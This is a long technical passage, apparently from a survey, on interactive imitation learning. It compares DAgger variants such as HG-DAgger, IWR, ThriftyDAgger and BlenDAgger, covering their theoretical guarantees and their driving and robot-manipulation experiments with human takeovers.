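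### Learning what the expert's actions are worth

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) build on both studies in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* and give a partial answer. Their novice needs to represent only the expert's value function, not the expert's policy. The value function, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward if somebody takes action a in state s and the expert drives from then on.

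The value function can be much simpler than the policy. Suppose two lanes are equally good and a driver chooses between them based on the billboards along the road. To copy this driver, the novice would have to learn how every billboard affects the choice, even though the billboards don't affect either lane's value. Viano and colleagues construct a family of tasks like this in which any model class guaranteed to contain the expert's policy must be exponentially large, while a class of value functions with two parameters is enough.

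Their algorithm, OVI, learns a separate policy for each time step, beginning with the first:

1. Let the policies for the earlier steps drive up to step t in many runs, and ask the expert for the right action in each state they reach.
2. Among all candidate value functions, find the one that rates the expert's actions highest compared with the novice's.
3. Make the novice more likely to choose actions that this function rates highly.
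4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, keep the average of the resulting policies for step t, and go on to step t + 1.

The novice never observes a reward, but the method works because the novice's total shortfall equals the difference in value between the expert's actions and its own, added up over the states the novice reaches. The true value function is unknown, but it is one of the candidate value functions. So once no candidate assigns much higher value to the expert's actions than to the novice's, the true function doesn't either.

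Viano and colleagues prove that no offline method can do this in general. Even with only two candidate value functions and two time steps, an offline learner may need a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states. Methods that choose actions only by their estimated value, as OVI does, can fail even with unlimited demonstrations. Suppose two roads are equally good for a driver who knows both, and the expert always takes the left one. A novice that chooses only by value has no reason to prefer the left road, so it takes the right one half the time. The demonstrations don't show how to drive there, but an interactive expert can tell the novice what to do as soon as it arrives.

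This offline barrier disappears if the expert is optimal and the demonstrations cover the states well enough, which Viano and colleagues consider hard to achieve in practice. Interaction isn't enough if the novice can represent only the reward for each step and not the expert's value function, because it can't tell from the reward which actions lead to good states later.

OVI's guarantee is far too weak to plan an experiment with. The number of answers it requires from the expert grows like T⁵ divided by the fourth power of the tolerated shortfall. For T = 100, a total reward of at most 1 and a tolerated shortfall of 0.1, these factors alone come to 10^14. A variant reduces the number of expert answers to the order of 10^8 but doesn't reduce the number of runs the novice has to drive.

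### Shrinking the novice's network

Viano and colleagues tested OVI on four standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The novices also had two hidden layers, with 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 or 2 units each. The offline methods received ten expert runs, while the interactive ones received labels for ten rounds of the novice's own runs. The researchers repeated the experiments 50 times.

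With 64 units per layer, cloning and DAgger both did well on all four tasks, but they got worse as the networks shrank. OVI did best at every size and still did well with only two units per layer. SPOIL, an offline method that also learns a value function, generally got worse faster than OVI.

DAgger's decline is the result most relevant to interaction. DAgger did poorly with a small network, even with the expert's labels for the states it visited, because it trained the network to copy actions that the network couldn't represent. In these tests, neither interaction nor a value function was enough on its own. But the version of OVI in the experiments uses a single policy for all time steps, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. A small network is also only one reason a novice might fall short of an expert. If a self-driving car can't read a police officer's gesture, it can't represent the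 value of driving on any better than it can represent the expert's policy, because both depend on the gesture.

### Experts who make mistakes

The bound of Foster and colleagues also assumes that demonstrations contain no errors. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption. In its model, a random action replaces the expert's at each step with probability η, and the goal is for the novice to do as well as the expert would without these errors. Unlike the noise in DART, these errors appear in the labels.

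The number of demonstrations that offline learning needs then grows exponentially with the horizon, by a factor of 1/(1 − η) per step. With η = 0.01 and T = 600, only about one demonstration in 400 is free of slips, and the others may spend much of their time in states that the error-free expert would never visit. In the interactive setting, the novice drives without slips, and the expert's label is still right 99 percent of the time in each state the novice reaches, so the number of rounds needed grows only with T². For most of their results, Sriraman and colleagues assume that the learner knows how often and in what way the expert slips, which nobody knows about a human driver.

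Sriraman and colleagues developed this model to explain a puzzle about language models. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores them, much as a DAgger expert labels the novice's states. They cite earlier work in which on-policy distillation did better than training on the teacher's answers, even when both models had the same architecture and the teacher should have been realizable.

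Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, found no such advantage. They made each teacher by further training the model its student started from. On an arithmetic puzzle and on math problems, students trained on the teacher's written answers matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation was no faster and produced no better students. Students trained on a much stronger model's written answers fell well short of that model. This supports the view that realizability decides whether plain imitation is enough. But the study didn't test on-policy distillation from the stronger model, so it doesn't show whether interaction would have closed the gap.

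### A robot with a human supervisor

These results conflict less than their titles suggest, because they rest on different assumptions about realizability, the effort a label takes and recoverability. When a person supervises a robot, realizability is the least plausible of these assumptions, because the person acts on some information the robot lacks. Cloning therefore isn't guaranteed to do as well as interaction. Interaction isn't guaranteed to do better either, because the missing information also affects the value function that OVI needs.

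Recoverability varies within a single drive. With R = T = 1,000, a drift that takes two seconds to correct has u = 20, and an answer is worth up to 50 demonstrated pairs. Next to a cliff, u is close to 1,000 and an answer is worth about one pair. Because u is defined by the worst mistake in the task, one dangerous stretch of road removes the guaranteed advantage for the whole route.

How long a label takes depends on how the person gives it. STAGGER's expert has to name a steering angle for one isolated moment, which takes several seconds and feels unnatural. A supervisor who takes the wheel for three seconds produces 30 labels just by driving. Even if noticing the problem takes another two seconds, each label takes about 0.17 seconds, less than twice as long as in an ordinary demonstration. Li and Zhang acknowledge that short corrective segments may take less effort than labeling each of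 their states separately, but they leave such segments out of their cost model. Their guarantee wouldn't carry over directly anyway, because it requires states picked at random from the novice's runs, and during a takeover the person chooses when the labels start and where the car goes next.

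## Why humans are given control, and how HG-DAgger works

Who controls the car also affects label quality. DAgger assumes that the expert's label for a state is the action the expert would take there. A planning program outputs the same action whether or not the car executes it. But a human driver decides how far to turn the wheel partly by watching how the car responds, and under DAgger the car mostly responds to the novice.

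### Steering a drone that doesn't respond

Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues ran into this problem in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012), when they used DAgger to teach a small drone to fly between trees. The drone flew forward at a fixed speed, and a linear novice chose its sideways velocity from the camera image. After the first round, a pilot watched the images and moved a joystick to show the right command, which a computer recorded but didn't send to the drone. The pilot could easily tell whether to go left or right, but had much more trouble judging how sharply to turn without seeing the drone react. The pilot often turned too far, and a novice that copies such commands can quickly get worse.

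The pilot's reaction time also delayed the labels. Suppose the lane-keeping car drifts 1 centimeter to the right at every step, and the driver's label is always the right correction for where the car was half a second earlier. When the car is 30 centimeters off, the label is the correction for 25 centimeters. A novice that copies these labels perfectly will settle 5 centimeters to the right of the center, even though the driver judged every position correctly.

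The drone team drew a line on the pilot's screen to show roughly where the current joystick command would take the drone, and they let the pilot label recordings afterwards at a third of the original speed. With these changes, DAgger worked well. In an indoor test, after three rounds the pilot no longer had to step in, and in real forests the drone avoided more than 680 trees over more than 3 kilometers. People can therefore give usable labels without being in control, at least for a single left–right command, but they need a special display and a lot of time.

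Labeling actions for a robot arm is much harder. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a 30-second task with 20 actions a second. A person would have to label 600 states per run, and each label is a movement and rotation in three dimensions. Zhang and Cho (2016) write in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that constant labeling soon exhausts a human driver.

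### Joystick against mouse

The year before DART, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) compared the two ways of using a person's time (*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*). They call ordinary demonstrations "human-centric", because the human determines which states enter the data, and DAgger "robot-centric".

Ten students taught a robot arm to push into a cluster of four objects until at least one was 10 centimeters from the others. Each student began by giving 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations to train one network and labeled 40 of the novice policy's runs to train another with DAgger. To label a run, they watched it at half speed and used a mouse to indicate how the arm should have moved. The networks trained only on demonstrations succeeded in about 60 percent of tests, and those trained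 with DAgger in about 40 percent.

To check the labels, the researchers asked five of the students to steer the arm through five more demonstrations and then label the same runs with the mouse. The correlation between the students' labels and their own earlier actions was 0.60 for the arm's rotation and only 0.22 for its extension, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This is direct evidence that a person's labels can differ greatly from what that person does when in control. The evidence covers only labels given afterwards, because nobody in this study shared control with a moving robot.

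Poor labels may not explain the whole gap in success. The novice's runs often led to places where the arm had to back up or change direction quickly, which is harder to learn. On held-out recordings, the DAgger networks had an average error of 3.4 millimeters in extension, compared with 2.1 for the networks trained on demonstrations. But when Laskey and colleagues simulated a small grid and had a program give perfect labels, DAgger did better than demonstrations if the novice was linear and equally well if it was flexible. So the students' labels probably caused much of the gap, although a grid has fewer awkward situations than a table full of loose objects.

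An untrained novice can also spoil the data even when every label is correct. Laskey and colleagues prove this with a robot that makes three choices between left and right, using a policy that can only be "always left" or "always right". The expert goes left at all three choices unless the robot slips to the right at the first, which happens one time in four. The expert then goes right at the other two. "Always left" is the better policy, averaging 0.5 disagreements with the expert per run, compared with 1 for "always right".

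Suppose the only demonstration contains the slip. Its labels are left, right and right, so the novice learns "always right". In each later run it goes right and collects the same three labels, so DAgger never corrects the mistake. More demonstrations would correct it, because three out of four contain only lefts. Starting with four demonstrations instead of one reduces the risk from 1 in 4 to 1 in 256.

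### Control that comes and goes

DAgger can also choose at random, at each step, whether to carry out the expert's action or the learner's. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane et al., 2018) argues that this may make a human's labels worse. If the expert's share β is one half and the car takes ten actions a second, control switches between the human and the learner about five times a second. The car then responds to the human's steering only some of the time, which feels like a delay. People are sensitive to small delays and may respond by turning the wheel harder.

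A similar problem in aviation is pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's own corrections keep an aircraft swinging. Pilots who notice that an automatic system has reduced their control often react more strongly, and the pilot and the system then work against each other. Kelly and colleagues also point out that switching between two controllers can make a vehicle unstable even if each is stable by itself.

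A larger β gives the driver more control and makes training safer, but at β = 1 the method is just behavior cloning. Kelly and colleagues doubt that there is always a good value in between. Finding one through experiments on a real car would also be expensive and could be dangerous.

### The gate in HG-DAgger

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the human takes over when the novice seems to have entered an unsafe situation, steers the car back to safety and then returns control. During the takeover, the novice has no influence on the car.

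Kelly and colleagues call the states in which the human is content to let the novice drive the permitted set, P. The gate g is 0 for a state x inside P and 1 outside it. In round i, the policy that drives the car is

π_i(x) = g(x) π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) π_N,i(o),

where π_H is the human's policy, π_N,i is the current novice and o is what the novice observes of the state. The formula resembles DAgger's mixture of two drivers, with the human's judgment in place of the random draw. It also makes explicit that the human sees more than the novice does.

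The full procedure is:

1. Record ordinary demonstrations and train the first novice on them by behavior cloning.
2. Let the novice drive. Whenever the human takes over, note how uncertain the novice was at that moment.
3. During the takeover, store each observation with the human's action.
4. Stop storing labels when the human hands control back.
5. After several runs, add the new pairs to the dataset and train the next novice on all of it.
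6. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, then compute a threshold from the uncertainties noted in step 2.

The initial demonstrations show normal driving, and the takeovers show how to get back to it. In both cases, the human has full control while giving labels.

In the lane-keeping example, suppose the human tolerates an offset of up to 50 centimeters. The novice drifts 1 centimeter per step, so the human takes over after 50 steps, or five seconds. The human then removes a tenth of the offset at each step and reaches 5 centimeters about 22 steps later. The labels from these 22 steps are enough to teach the novice the correction −x/10. The human doesn't label the 50 steps of drift, so DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply.

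The formula simplifies how people decide when to take over. It treats P as a fixed set, but a supervisor may trust the novice more as it improves, or pay less attention after an hour. The gate also depends on more than the current state. At 30 centimeters from the center, for example, the novice is still in control on the way out, but the human is in control on the way back.

### A threshold from the last takeovers

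Nobody can write down P, but HG-DAgger estimates it from the takeovers. The novice is an ensemble of several networks that learn the same task and whose outputs are combined. The networks tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. This idea comes from *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), which calls the disagreement "doubt" and lets the user choose how much to allow.

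Kelly and colleagues compute doubt by taking the variance of each output across the networks, squaring these variances, adding them up and taking the square root. If the variance is 0.03 for steering and 0.04 for speed, the doubt is 0.05. The threshold τ is the average doubt in the last quarter of takeovers, so after 40 takeovers it is the average over the last ten. Later takeovers are more relevant because they happened with novices that resemble the final one. The estimated permitted set contains every state where the doubt is at most τ.

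During training in the original HG-DAgger, the human decides when to take over, without using this threshold. Kelly and colleagues used τ only to assess the finished novice, and suggested that a car could later use it to decide when to switch to a more cautious controller. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes HG-DAgger differently, as one of several methods that use a learned estimate of the novice's competence to decide when it is in control.

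### The driving study

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane, one-way road with parked cars about every 30 meters, in randomly chosen lanes. The novice had to weave between the parked cars without leaving the road. It chose a steering angle and a speed based on its own car's position, angle and speed, and the distances to the lane edges and the nearest obstacles.

Every method started from a novice cloned from 10,000 human labels, then went through five rounds of about 2,000 new labels each. The last HG-DAgger round had fewer because the novice hardly needed help anymore. The methods received roughly the same number of labels, but HG-DAgger took more human time because the human also had to watch the novice between takeovers, when no labels were collected.

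In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than the other methods. DAgger's performance became erratic in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the driver felt more lag as the novice's share of the driving grew, and so gave worse labels. But they didn't measure label quality, and the example from Cheng and Boots shows that DAgger's novices can get worse from round to round even when every label is right.

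The tests on a real car used simulated obstacles. One person sat ready to prevent accidents, while another, who could see the simulated road, supervised the novice with a second steering wheel and pedals. Turning the wheel started a takeover and pressing a button ended it. The results on five fixed obstacle layouts were:

| | Collisions | Road departures | Difference from human steering |
|---|---|---|---|
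| Behavior cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.117 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.106 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

The last column compares how often the novice and the human used each steering angle, and lower values mean more human-like steering.

Kelly and colleagues warn that there is too little data from the real car for firm conclusions, and treat the results as a reason to test the method further. The reported rates imply that the cloned novice and the DAgger novice each drove about a kilometer. If HG-DAgger's novice had the same true incident rates as DAgger's, it would still have about a one-in-seven chance of driving a kilometer without a collision or road departure. The advantage over cloning is more convincing, since a novice that leaves the road six times per kilometer on average would have only a 1-in-400 chance of staying on it for a kilometer. Both calculations treat incidents as independent,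 and the study trained only one novice of each kind for these tests.

The comparison also used a form of DAgger in which the expert's share of the driving started at 85 percent and shrank by a factor of 0.85 after each round, so it was still about 44 percent in the fifth. The driver therefore had to cope with frequent random switches of control throughout. The study doesn't show how HG-DAgger compares with DAgger when a person labels slowed-down recordings, as the drone pilot did.

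Kelly and colleagues tested the estimated permitted set by starting the final novice inside and outside it in simulation. The novice had about 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometer when it started inside the set, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 departures when it started outside. Departures lasted 1.6 seconds on average for inside starts and 3.7 seconds for outside starts. The threshold is therefore informative about risk, but some of the difference may be trivial. The starting positions covered a width of 12 meters and the road was only 6 meters wide, so some starts were probably already off the road.

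In a second, more convincing check, the researchers used doubt to predict which parts of the area around the car were free road and which were obstacles or off the road, on 40 random obstacle layouts. The learned threshold was close to the best possible one, and raising it by a fairly small factor made dangerous areas look safe.

Kelly and colleagues say HG-DAgger isn't suitable for tasks where the human can't quickly recognize and react to an unsafe situation. A late takeover also changes which states receive labels.

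### Keeping the novice's own driving

Mandlekar and colleagues think HG-DAgger discards too much data. If the next novice trains without the steps the current one did well, its behavior may change considerably. It may then fail in new places, or never reach the states where the human provided corrections.

Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) keeps the novice's steps along with the human's takeovers. It stores the two in separate pools and draws half of each training batch from each pool. If the novice drove for 9,000 steps and the human for 1,000, each human step counts nine times as much as each novice step. The human doesn't label the novice's steps, so the next novice learns to repeat the current one's actions on those steps, including any mistakes that led to a takeover.

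People watched a simulated robot arm in a web browser. They held down a button on a phone to take over, and then moved the phone to move the arm. In one task, the arm had to thread a rod through a ring. In the other, it had to put a pod into a coffee machine and close the lid. Each method started from 30 demonstrations and then received about the same number of further human actions, either as takeovers or as complete demonstrations:

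| | Threading, success rate | Coffee machine, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cloned novice | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| More demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

HG-DAgger did no better than extra demonstrations at threading, and its lead on the coffee task is small compared with the variation between runs. Mandlekar and colleagues then applied IWR's training method to the data that HG-DAgger had collected, including the novice's steps. Success rose to 87.3 percent for threading and 85.6 percent for coffee. The takeovers were therefore good enough, and HG-DAgger lost performance because of how it handled the rest of the data. Balancing the pools also matters, since IWR without balancing reached only 74.7 percent at threading. These figures come from the best saved version of each novice, so they are probably somewhat too high for every method.

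Training on the novice's own steps doesn't always help. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, used IWR's training method in simulation, but on a real robot they found that including the novice's driving made the next novice worse. They suspect the novice drove less well on the real robot than in simulation. For the real robot, they took half of each batch from takeovers and half from the original demonstrations. An engineer should probably keep the novice's steps only if the novice already handles most of the task well.

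### Letting the robot ask for help

Both HG-DAgger and IWR need someone to watch the novice all the time. A safety driver can do this for one car, but one person can't do it for twenty warehouse robots. In robot-gated methods, the system determines when to request help, so the human can do other work.

Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger trains a second network to predict whether the novice's steering differs from the expert's by more than a set amount. When the network predicts that it does, the expert drives, and only those states go into the dataset. This prediction may be easier than driving, because the network might only have to tell a crowded road from an empty one. In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed far fewer labels than DAgger and drove more laps without a crash. The expert was a program, so the experiment doesn't show how well a person would cope with sudden requests to take over.

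EnsembleDAgger lets the novice act only if its action is close to the expert's and its doubt is low. Menda and colleagues use both conditions because a fixed limit on the difference between the two actions is too strict on an open road and too loose next to a wall. The novice's action may also match the expert's by chance in a state unlike those it was trained on. But the method compares the actions at every step, so the expert has to keep supplying them, as *CubeDAgger* (2025) also notes. A human expert would again be steering without feedback whenever the novice is in control.

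Frequent requests are a burden even if each one is short. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure this burden as

B = L × C + D,

where C is the number of switches between robot and human, L is the time one switch takes and D is the time the human spends in control, all counted in steps. Ten takeovers of two steps each involve 20 switches and 20 steps of control. With L = 10, the burden is 220. Two takeovers of ten steps provide the same number of labels for a burden of 60.

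LazyDAgger starts a takeover in the same way as SafeDAgger but ends it differently. While the human is in control, the system can compare the human's actions with those the novice would have chosen. To avoid constant switching, it takes control back only when the difference is well below the level that triggers a request. On three simulated robots, this reduced the number of switches by 46 to 79 percent compared with SafeDAgger. However, LazyDAgger's takeovers were longer, so for the simulated ant the total burden was lower only if a switch took longer than 7.6 steps. Like DART, the method also adds random noise to the supervisor's movements. The supervisors in these simulations were programs, and a person might experience the noise as unreliable steering.

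*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has the robot request help when a state is unfamiliar or when the estimated chance of finishing the task is low. The second condition covers familiar states where a small mistake still matters, such as when a feeding robot brings a spoon to a person's mouth, as it may have done many times before. The user chooses how often the robot may request help, and the system sets its thresholds accordingly. At 1 percent, for example, each threshold is set so that only the most unfamiliar or riskiest 1 percent of earlier states exceed it. In a study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. The robots performed 80 percent better than with the next best method, and the people did 58 percent better at their own task.

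None of these signals is the same as a human's judgment. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a driving simulation in which the car ahead suddenly turned right. The human took over, but the ensemble's uncertainty estimate gave no warning. The paper's method, AIM, learns a score from a few initial human-gated runs. The score is low for the human's actions and high for novice actions that clearly differ from them. AIM also passes high scores back to earlier steps, so it can request help before a mistake. As the novice's actions become more like the human's, the scores fall and the requests become rarer. Cai and colleagues report a 40 percent improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency.

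The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What starts a takeover | What ends it | What the novice trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The human | The human | Takeovers |
| IWR | The human | The human | Takeovers and the novice's own steps, in equal shares |
| SafeDAgger | A large predicted difference from the expert | A small predicted difference | States flagged as unsafe |
| EnsembleDAgger | A large actual difference or high doubt | A small difference and low doubt | All states, with the expert's labels |
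| LazyDAgger | A large predicted difference | A very small actual difference | Takeovers |
| ThriftyDAgger | An unfamiliar or risky state | A small actual difference and low risk | Takeovers |
| AIM | A learned imitation of the human's decisions | A small actual difference | Takeovers |

The robot-gated methods also use initial demonstrations, except for AIM, which begins with human-gated runs. All but EnsembleDAgger collect labels as selectively as HG-DAgger does, although a program rather than a person chooses when to collect them. ThriftyDAgger and AIM keep the novice's own steps, but only to improve the gate.

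*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) tries to avoid building a separate gate for every task by using a general model that estimates how much of the task the robot has completed from camera images and a written instruction. The system calls a human if progress drops sharply, for instance because the robot has lost an object, or if progress stalls for some time. The same settings worked across simulated and real tasks. In four simulated tasks, the average of the share of failed runs it flagged and the share of successful runs it left alone was at least 96 percent. But this gate often reacts only after something has gone wrong, and *TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies takeover timing as a key factor in how useful the corrections are.

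### The jolt at handover

A takeover gives the human uninterrupted control, but the handover itself can disturb the robot. This is most obvious with robotic hands. Suppose the robot is holding a drill while the supervisor's hand, in a sensor glove, is relaxed and open. If the robot copies the glove as soon as the takeover begins, it opens its fingers and drops the drill. Li, Huang and colleagues call this a "gesture jump" in *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026).

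In their system, the robot copies only the movements the supervisor's hand makes after the takeover begins. If the supervisor keeps still, the robot's hand does too, whatever position the supervisor's fingers are in. The researchers tested this on a robot with two arms and two hands, with 56 movable joints. Compared with copying the glove directly, this made the sudden change in the hand's command 99.8 percent smaller in a task with a bread clip and about 99 percent smaller in the drill task.

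They also tested how well people could work after the handover, in ten trials per method with two operators. When picking up and sorting small parts with the new method, the operators had to repeat one grasp in total, compared with eight under direct copying, and the average time fell by 19.1 percent, from 52.9 to 42.8 seconds. Direct copying was better for pressing the drill's trigger. The operators succeeded in all ten trials with direct copying but in only eight with the new method, because the finger movements no longer matched exactly.

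The corrections also produced better policies. A large robot policy, already trained on 20 hours of demonstrations, was trained on one more hour of data. It performed 19 percent better on average when that hour contained corrections collected with the new system rather than more demonstrations, across three long tasks with ten test runs each. The supervisors could take over completely or use a "copilot" mode, which adds small human corrections to the robot's own movements. The copilot data generally gave the best results, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because it stays closer to what the robot does by itself. They also warn that people sometimes make poor movements in a panic, and that it is still unclear how best to learn from such data.

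BlenDAgger also mixes the human's and the novice's actions during a takeover. The human's share grows if they push hard, if they want to go in a different direction from the novice, or if the novice is in an unfamiliar situation. The change in the robot's movement at the start and end of a takeover was 57 percent smaller than with HG-DAgger. After five rounds of corrections by two of the researchers, the novice put a can into a cupboard in 70 percent of test runs, compared with 40 percent for HG-DAgger. The novice scooped almonds into a bag in 50 percent of runs, compared with 15 percent for HG-DAgger. Each success rate is based on 20 runs.

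The human still decides when a takeover starts and can get nearly full control by insisting, so these results conflict less than they first appear to with the argument that people need full control to give good labels. In a simulated task, the robot followed the human's command after 0.20 seconds with BlenDAgger, 0.15 seconds with HG-DAgger, and 1.15 seconds with a fixed half-and-half mixture. Random switching and long delays therefore seem more harmful than shared control itself. A different drawback of blending is that the recorded label is the mixed action, and on average about half of it came from the novice.

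Smith and colleagues also asked 14 people with little robotics experience to provide corrections. The participants finished the tasks faster with BlenDAgger but didn't find it smoother, even though the robot moved more smoothly. On the almond task, their HG-DAgger data reduced the novice's success rate to zero, while their BlenDAgger data improved it. Both methods gained less from the participants' corrections than from the researchers'. Full control lets people act naturally, but it doesn't make them experts at controlling a robot. Smith and colleagues note that a few skilled operators, often the researchers themselves, usually provide the corrections in such studies.

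## What the guarantee assumes about labels, and what gating removes

HG-DAgger gives the human full control during takeovers, but it leaves most of the novice's driving unlabeled. The guarantee that Ross and colleagues proved for DAgger shows what this puts at risk:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uT × (ε_N + γ_N + a term for the expert's share of the driving).

The regret γ_N and the last term can shrink from round to round, but the recoverability u and the error ε_N of the best available policy depend on what the expert can do and how the expert labels.

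### Four premises about the expert

DAgger's expert labels every state the car reaches. A fair sample of these states would be enough for the guarantee, which is why STAGGER needs only one randomly chosen label per run. But suppose the driver labels only 60 of the 600 steps in a one-minute drive, all of them when the car is near the edge, and the novice learns to match all 60. Its error on the other 540 steps could be anything from zero to 100 percent, so with u = 1 there could be up to 540 extra disagreements per run.

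The label also has to be the action the expert would take if they were driving. A driver who turns a disconnected wheel may turn it too far, as the drone pilot did with the joystick. If the labels differ from the driver's real actions in a fraction η of the states the novice visits, a novice with error ε relative to the labels can have an error as high as ε + η relative to the driver. With T = 600, u = 20 and η = 0.01, the mislabeled states can add as many as 120 steps outside the lane. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce η, and η doesn't show up in the training error.

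Full control should make η smaller, but people may still act worse in a takeover than in a demonstration. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks. Judged against a reference policy trained by trial and error, their corrections were worse than ordinary human demonstrations. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound for DAgger that compares the novice with the best possible policy instead of the expert, and the bound includes the expert's entire shortfall from that policy as a separate term.

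Labels can each be right and still contradict each other. Suppose a parked car blocks the middle of the road, and the driver passes it one meter to the left on half of the runs and one meter to the right on the others. A novice that minimizes squared error learns the average, which is to drive straight into the parked car. ε_N stays high even with more labels, because no single steering command fits both halves. The same happens if the driver reacts to something the camera doesn't show. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the fully trained robot and the human both succeeded about 70 to 80 percent of the time, but they tended to choose different actions in the same states. They had probably settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right.

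The expert has to be able to recover from the states the novice gets into, or u becomes large. Whether it can depends on the driver as well as the road. If the car starts to skid, a rally driver may straighten it within a second, which makes u about 10, while an ordinary driver may not recover at all. The theorem counts only mistakes in states the novice reaches, so if the novice stays well away from a cliff, the mistakes it would make near the edge don't count.

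Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How To Guide Your Learner*, think recoverability explains why DAgger did no better than cloning in their traffic simulator but beat it in most of their six Atari games. They didn't measure u in either setting.

### Two parts of the novice's error

The human gate improves the labels at the price of a fair sample. Call the gate open when the human has control and closed when the novice does. The states that the novice would reach on its own then fall into two groups, depending on whether the human would have taken over:

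error on the novice's own states = Pr(closed) × error when closed + Pr(open) × error when open.

HG-DAgger collects labels only for the second part. In an invented example with runs of 1,000 steps, the novice would spend 50 steps per run in states where the human takes over:

| | Steps | Error there | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate closed | 950 | 2% | 19 |
| Gate open, before training on takeovers | 50 | 40% | 20 |
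| Gate open, after training on takeovers | 50 | 4% | 2 |

Training on takeovers reduces the total from 39 disagreements to 21, of which 19 are in states without takeover labels. Even perfect takeover labels couldn't bring the total below 19 unless the novice also happened to improve in those states. Retraining could equally make the novice worse there, so IWR keeps the novice's own steps in the training data. Copying those steps can keep the error from rising but doesn't train the novice to reduce it.

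The labels for the second part are also incomplete. After the human takes over at 50 centimeters, the car turns back, so nobody labels the states at 90 centimeters or beyond the edge of the road, where the novice would have gone by itself. On the way back, the car passes through positions where the human would normally let the novice drive. If the offset were the whole state, the labels from these positions would also reduce the error with the gate closed. But in a real car, direction matters too. A car 30 centimeters off center needs a different steering angle when it is pointing back toward the center than when it is still drifting outward.

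Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, prove a bound in which this mismatch has its own term. The three researchers also developed AIM. Their bound on the novice's shortfall is of the order of

√(training error + label error) + δ_dist,

where δ_dist is the distance between the states the novice reaches alone and those in the training data. It ranges from 0 to 1. In the example above, the novice would spend 95 percent of its time in states that the takeover data leave out, so the distance would be at least 0.95. The theorem covers a different training method from HG-DAgger, so this figure only illustrates how large the mismatch can be.

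In that method, a simple model predicts where the car would have gone if the novice had kept repeating its action. The novice then learns to prefer the human's action over its own at the takeover and in the next few predicted states. Predicting farther ahead covers more of the states the novice would reach, but the human's original action suits the later ones less well. In a driving simulator, predicting four steps (0.4 seconds) ahead worked best. With real people supervising, the novice succeeded in 76 percent of test runs after 10,000 training steps, compared with 23 percent for IWR.

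The predictions add states beyond the takeover but nothing from the long stretches when the human saw no need to intervene. The theorem also assumes that the gate always responds the same way to the same state and action. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they also assume the human's corrections are optimal.

### When unlabeled mistakes are cheap

The 19 disagreements with the gate closed may do little harm, because the human was watching and saw no need to take over. Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee based on this idea. In their method, AdapMen, the expert takes over whenever the novice's next action would add more than p to the total cost, assuming the expert drove from then on. The gate therefore limits the price of a mistake to p wherever the novice stays in control. If f is the share of steps at which the expert has control and ε is the novice's error on those steps, then

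J(π) ≤ J(π*) + pT + fεT².

The first term accounts for the mistakes the gate tolerates. The second is cloning's bound multiplied by f, which measures how often the expert has to step in. With T = 1,000, p = 0.01, f = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are 10 and 200, while cloning's bound with the same ε is 10,000. A higher p makes takeovers rarer but raises the first term. At p = 0, the expert drives all the time and the bound is the same as cloning's. If serious mistakes are exponentially rarer than minor ones, a suitable p reduces the total to order εT, apart from logarithmic factors. This condition held in nearly all the tasks that Liu and colleagues checked.

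A guarantee is therefore possible without labels for every state, but this guarantee requires a gate that measures how much each action hurts performance and always applies the same limit. In the main driving experiments, the expert was a program with a learned estimate of this effect. No such estimate exists for a human driver. AdapMen can instead use the difference between the human's action and the novice's, but then it needs the human's action at every step, as EnsembleDAgger does. To derive their gate, Liu and colleagues also assume that retraining leaves the novice unchanged wherever the expert didn't take over, and HG-DAgger doesn't ensure this.

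Liu and colleagues also tested the methods with a human expert in the traffic simulator. HG-DAgger did only slightly better than behavioral cloning, while AdapMen did best and used fewer expert actions than HG-DAgger. They conclude that people are unreliable at choosing when to take over. That may be true, but the experiment appears to involve a single driver.

Luo and colleagues write that HG-DAgger keeps DAgger's regret bound even though it changes the state distribution. They don't prove this separately, and it holds only in a narrow sense. With a suitable loss, the novices' average regret on the takeover states still goes to zero, but these aren't the states the novice reaches alone.

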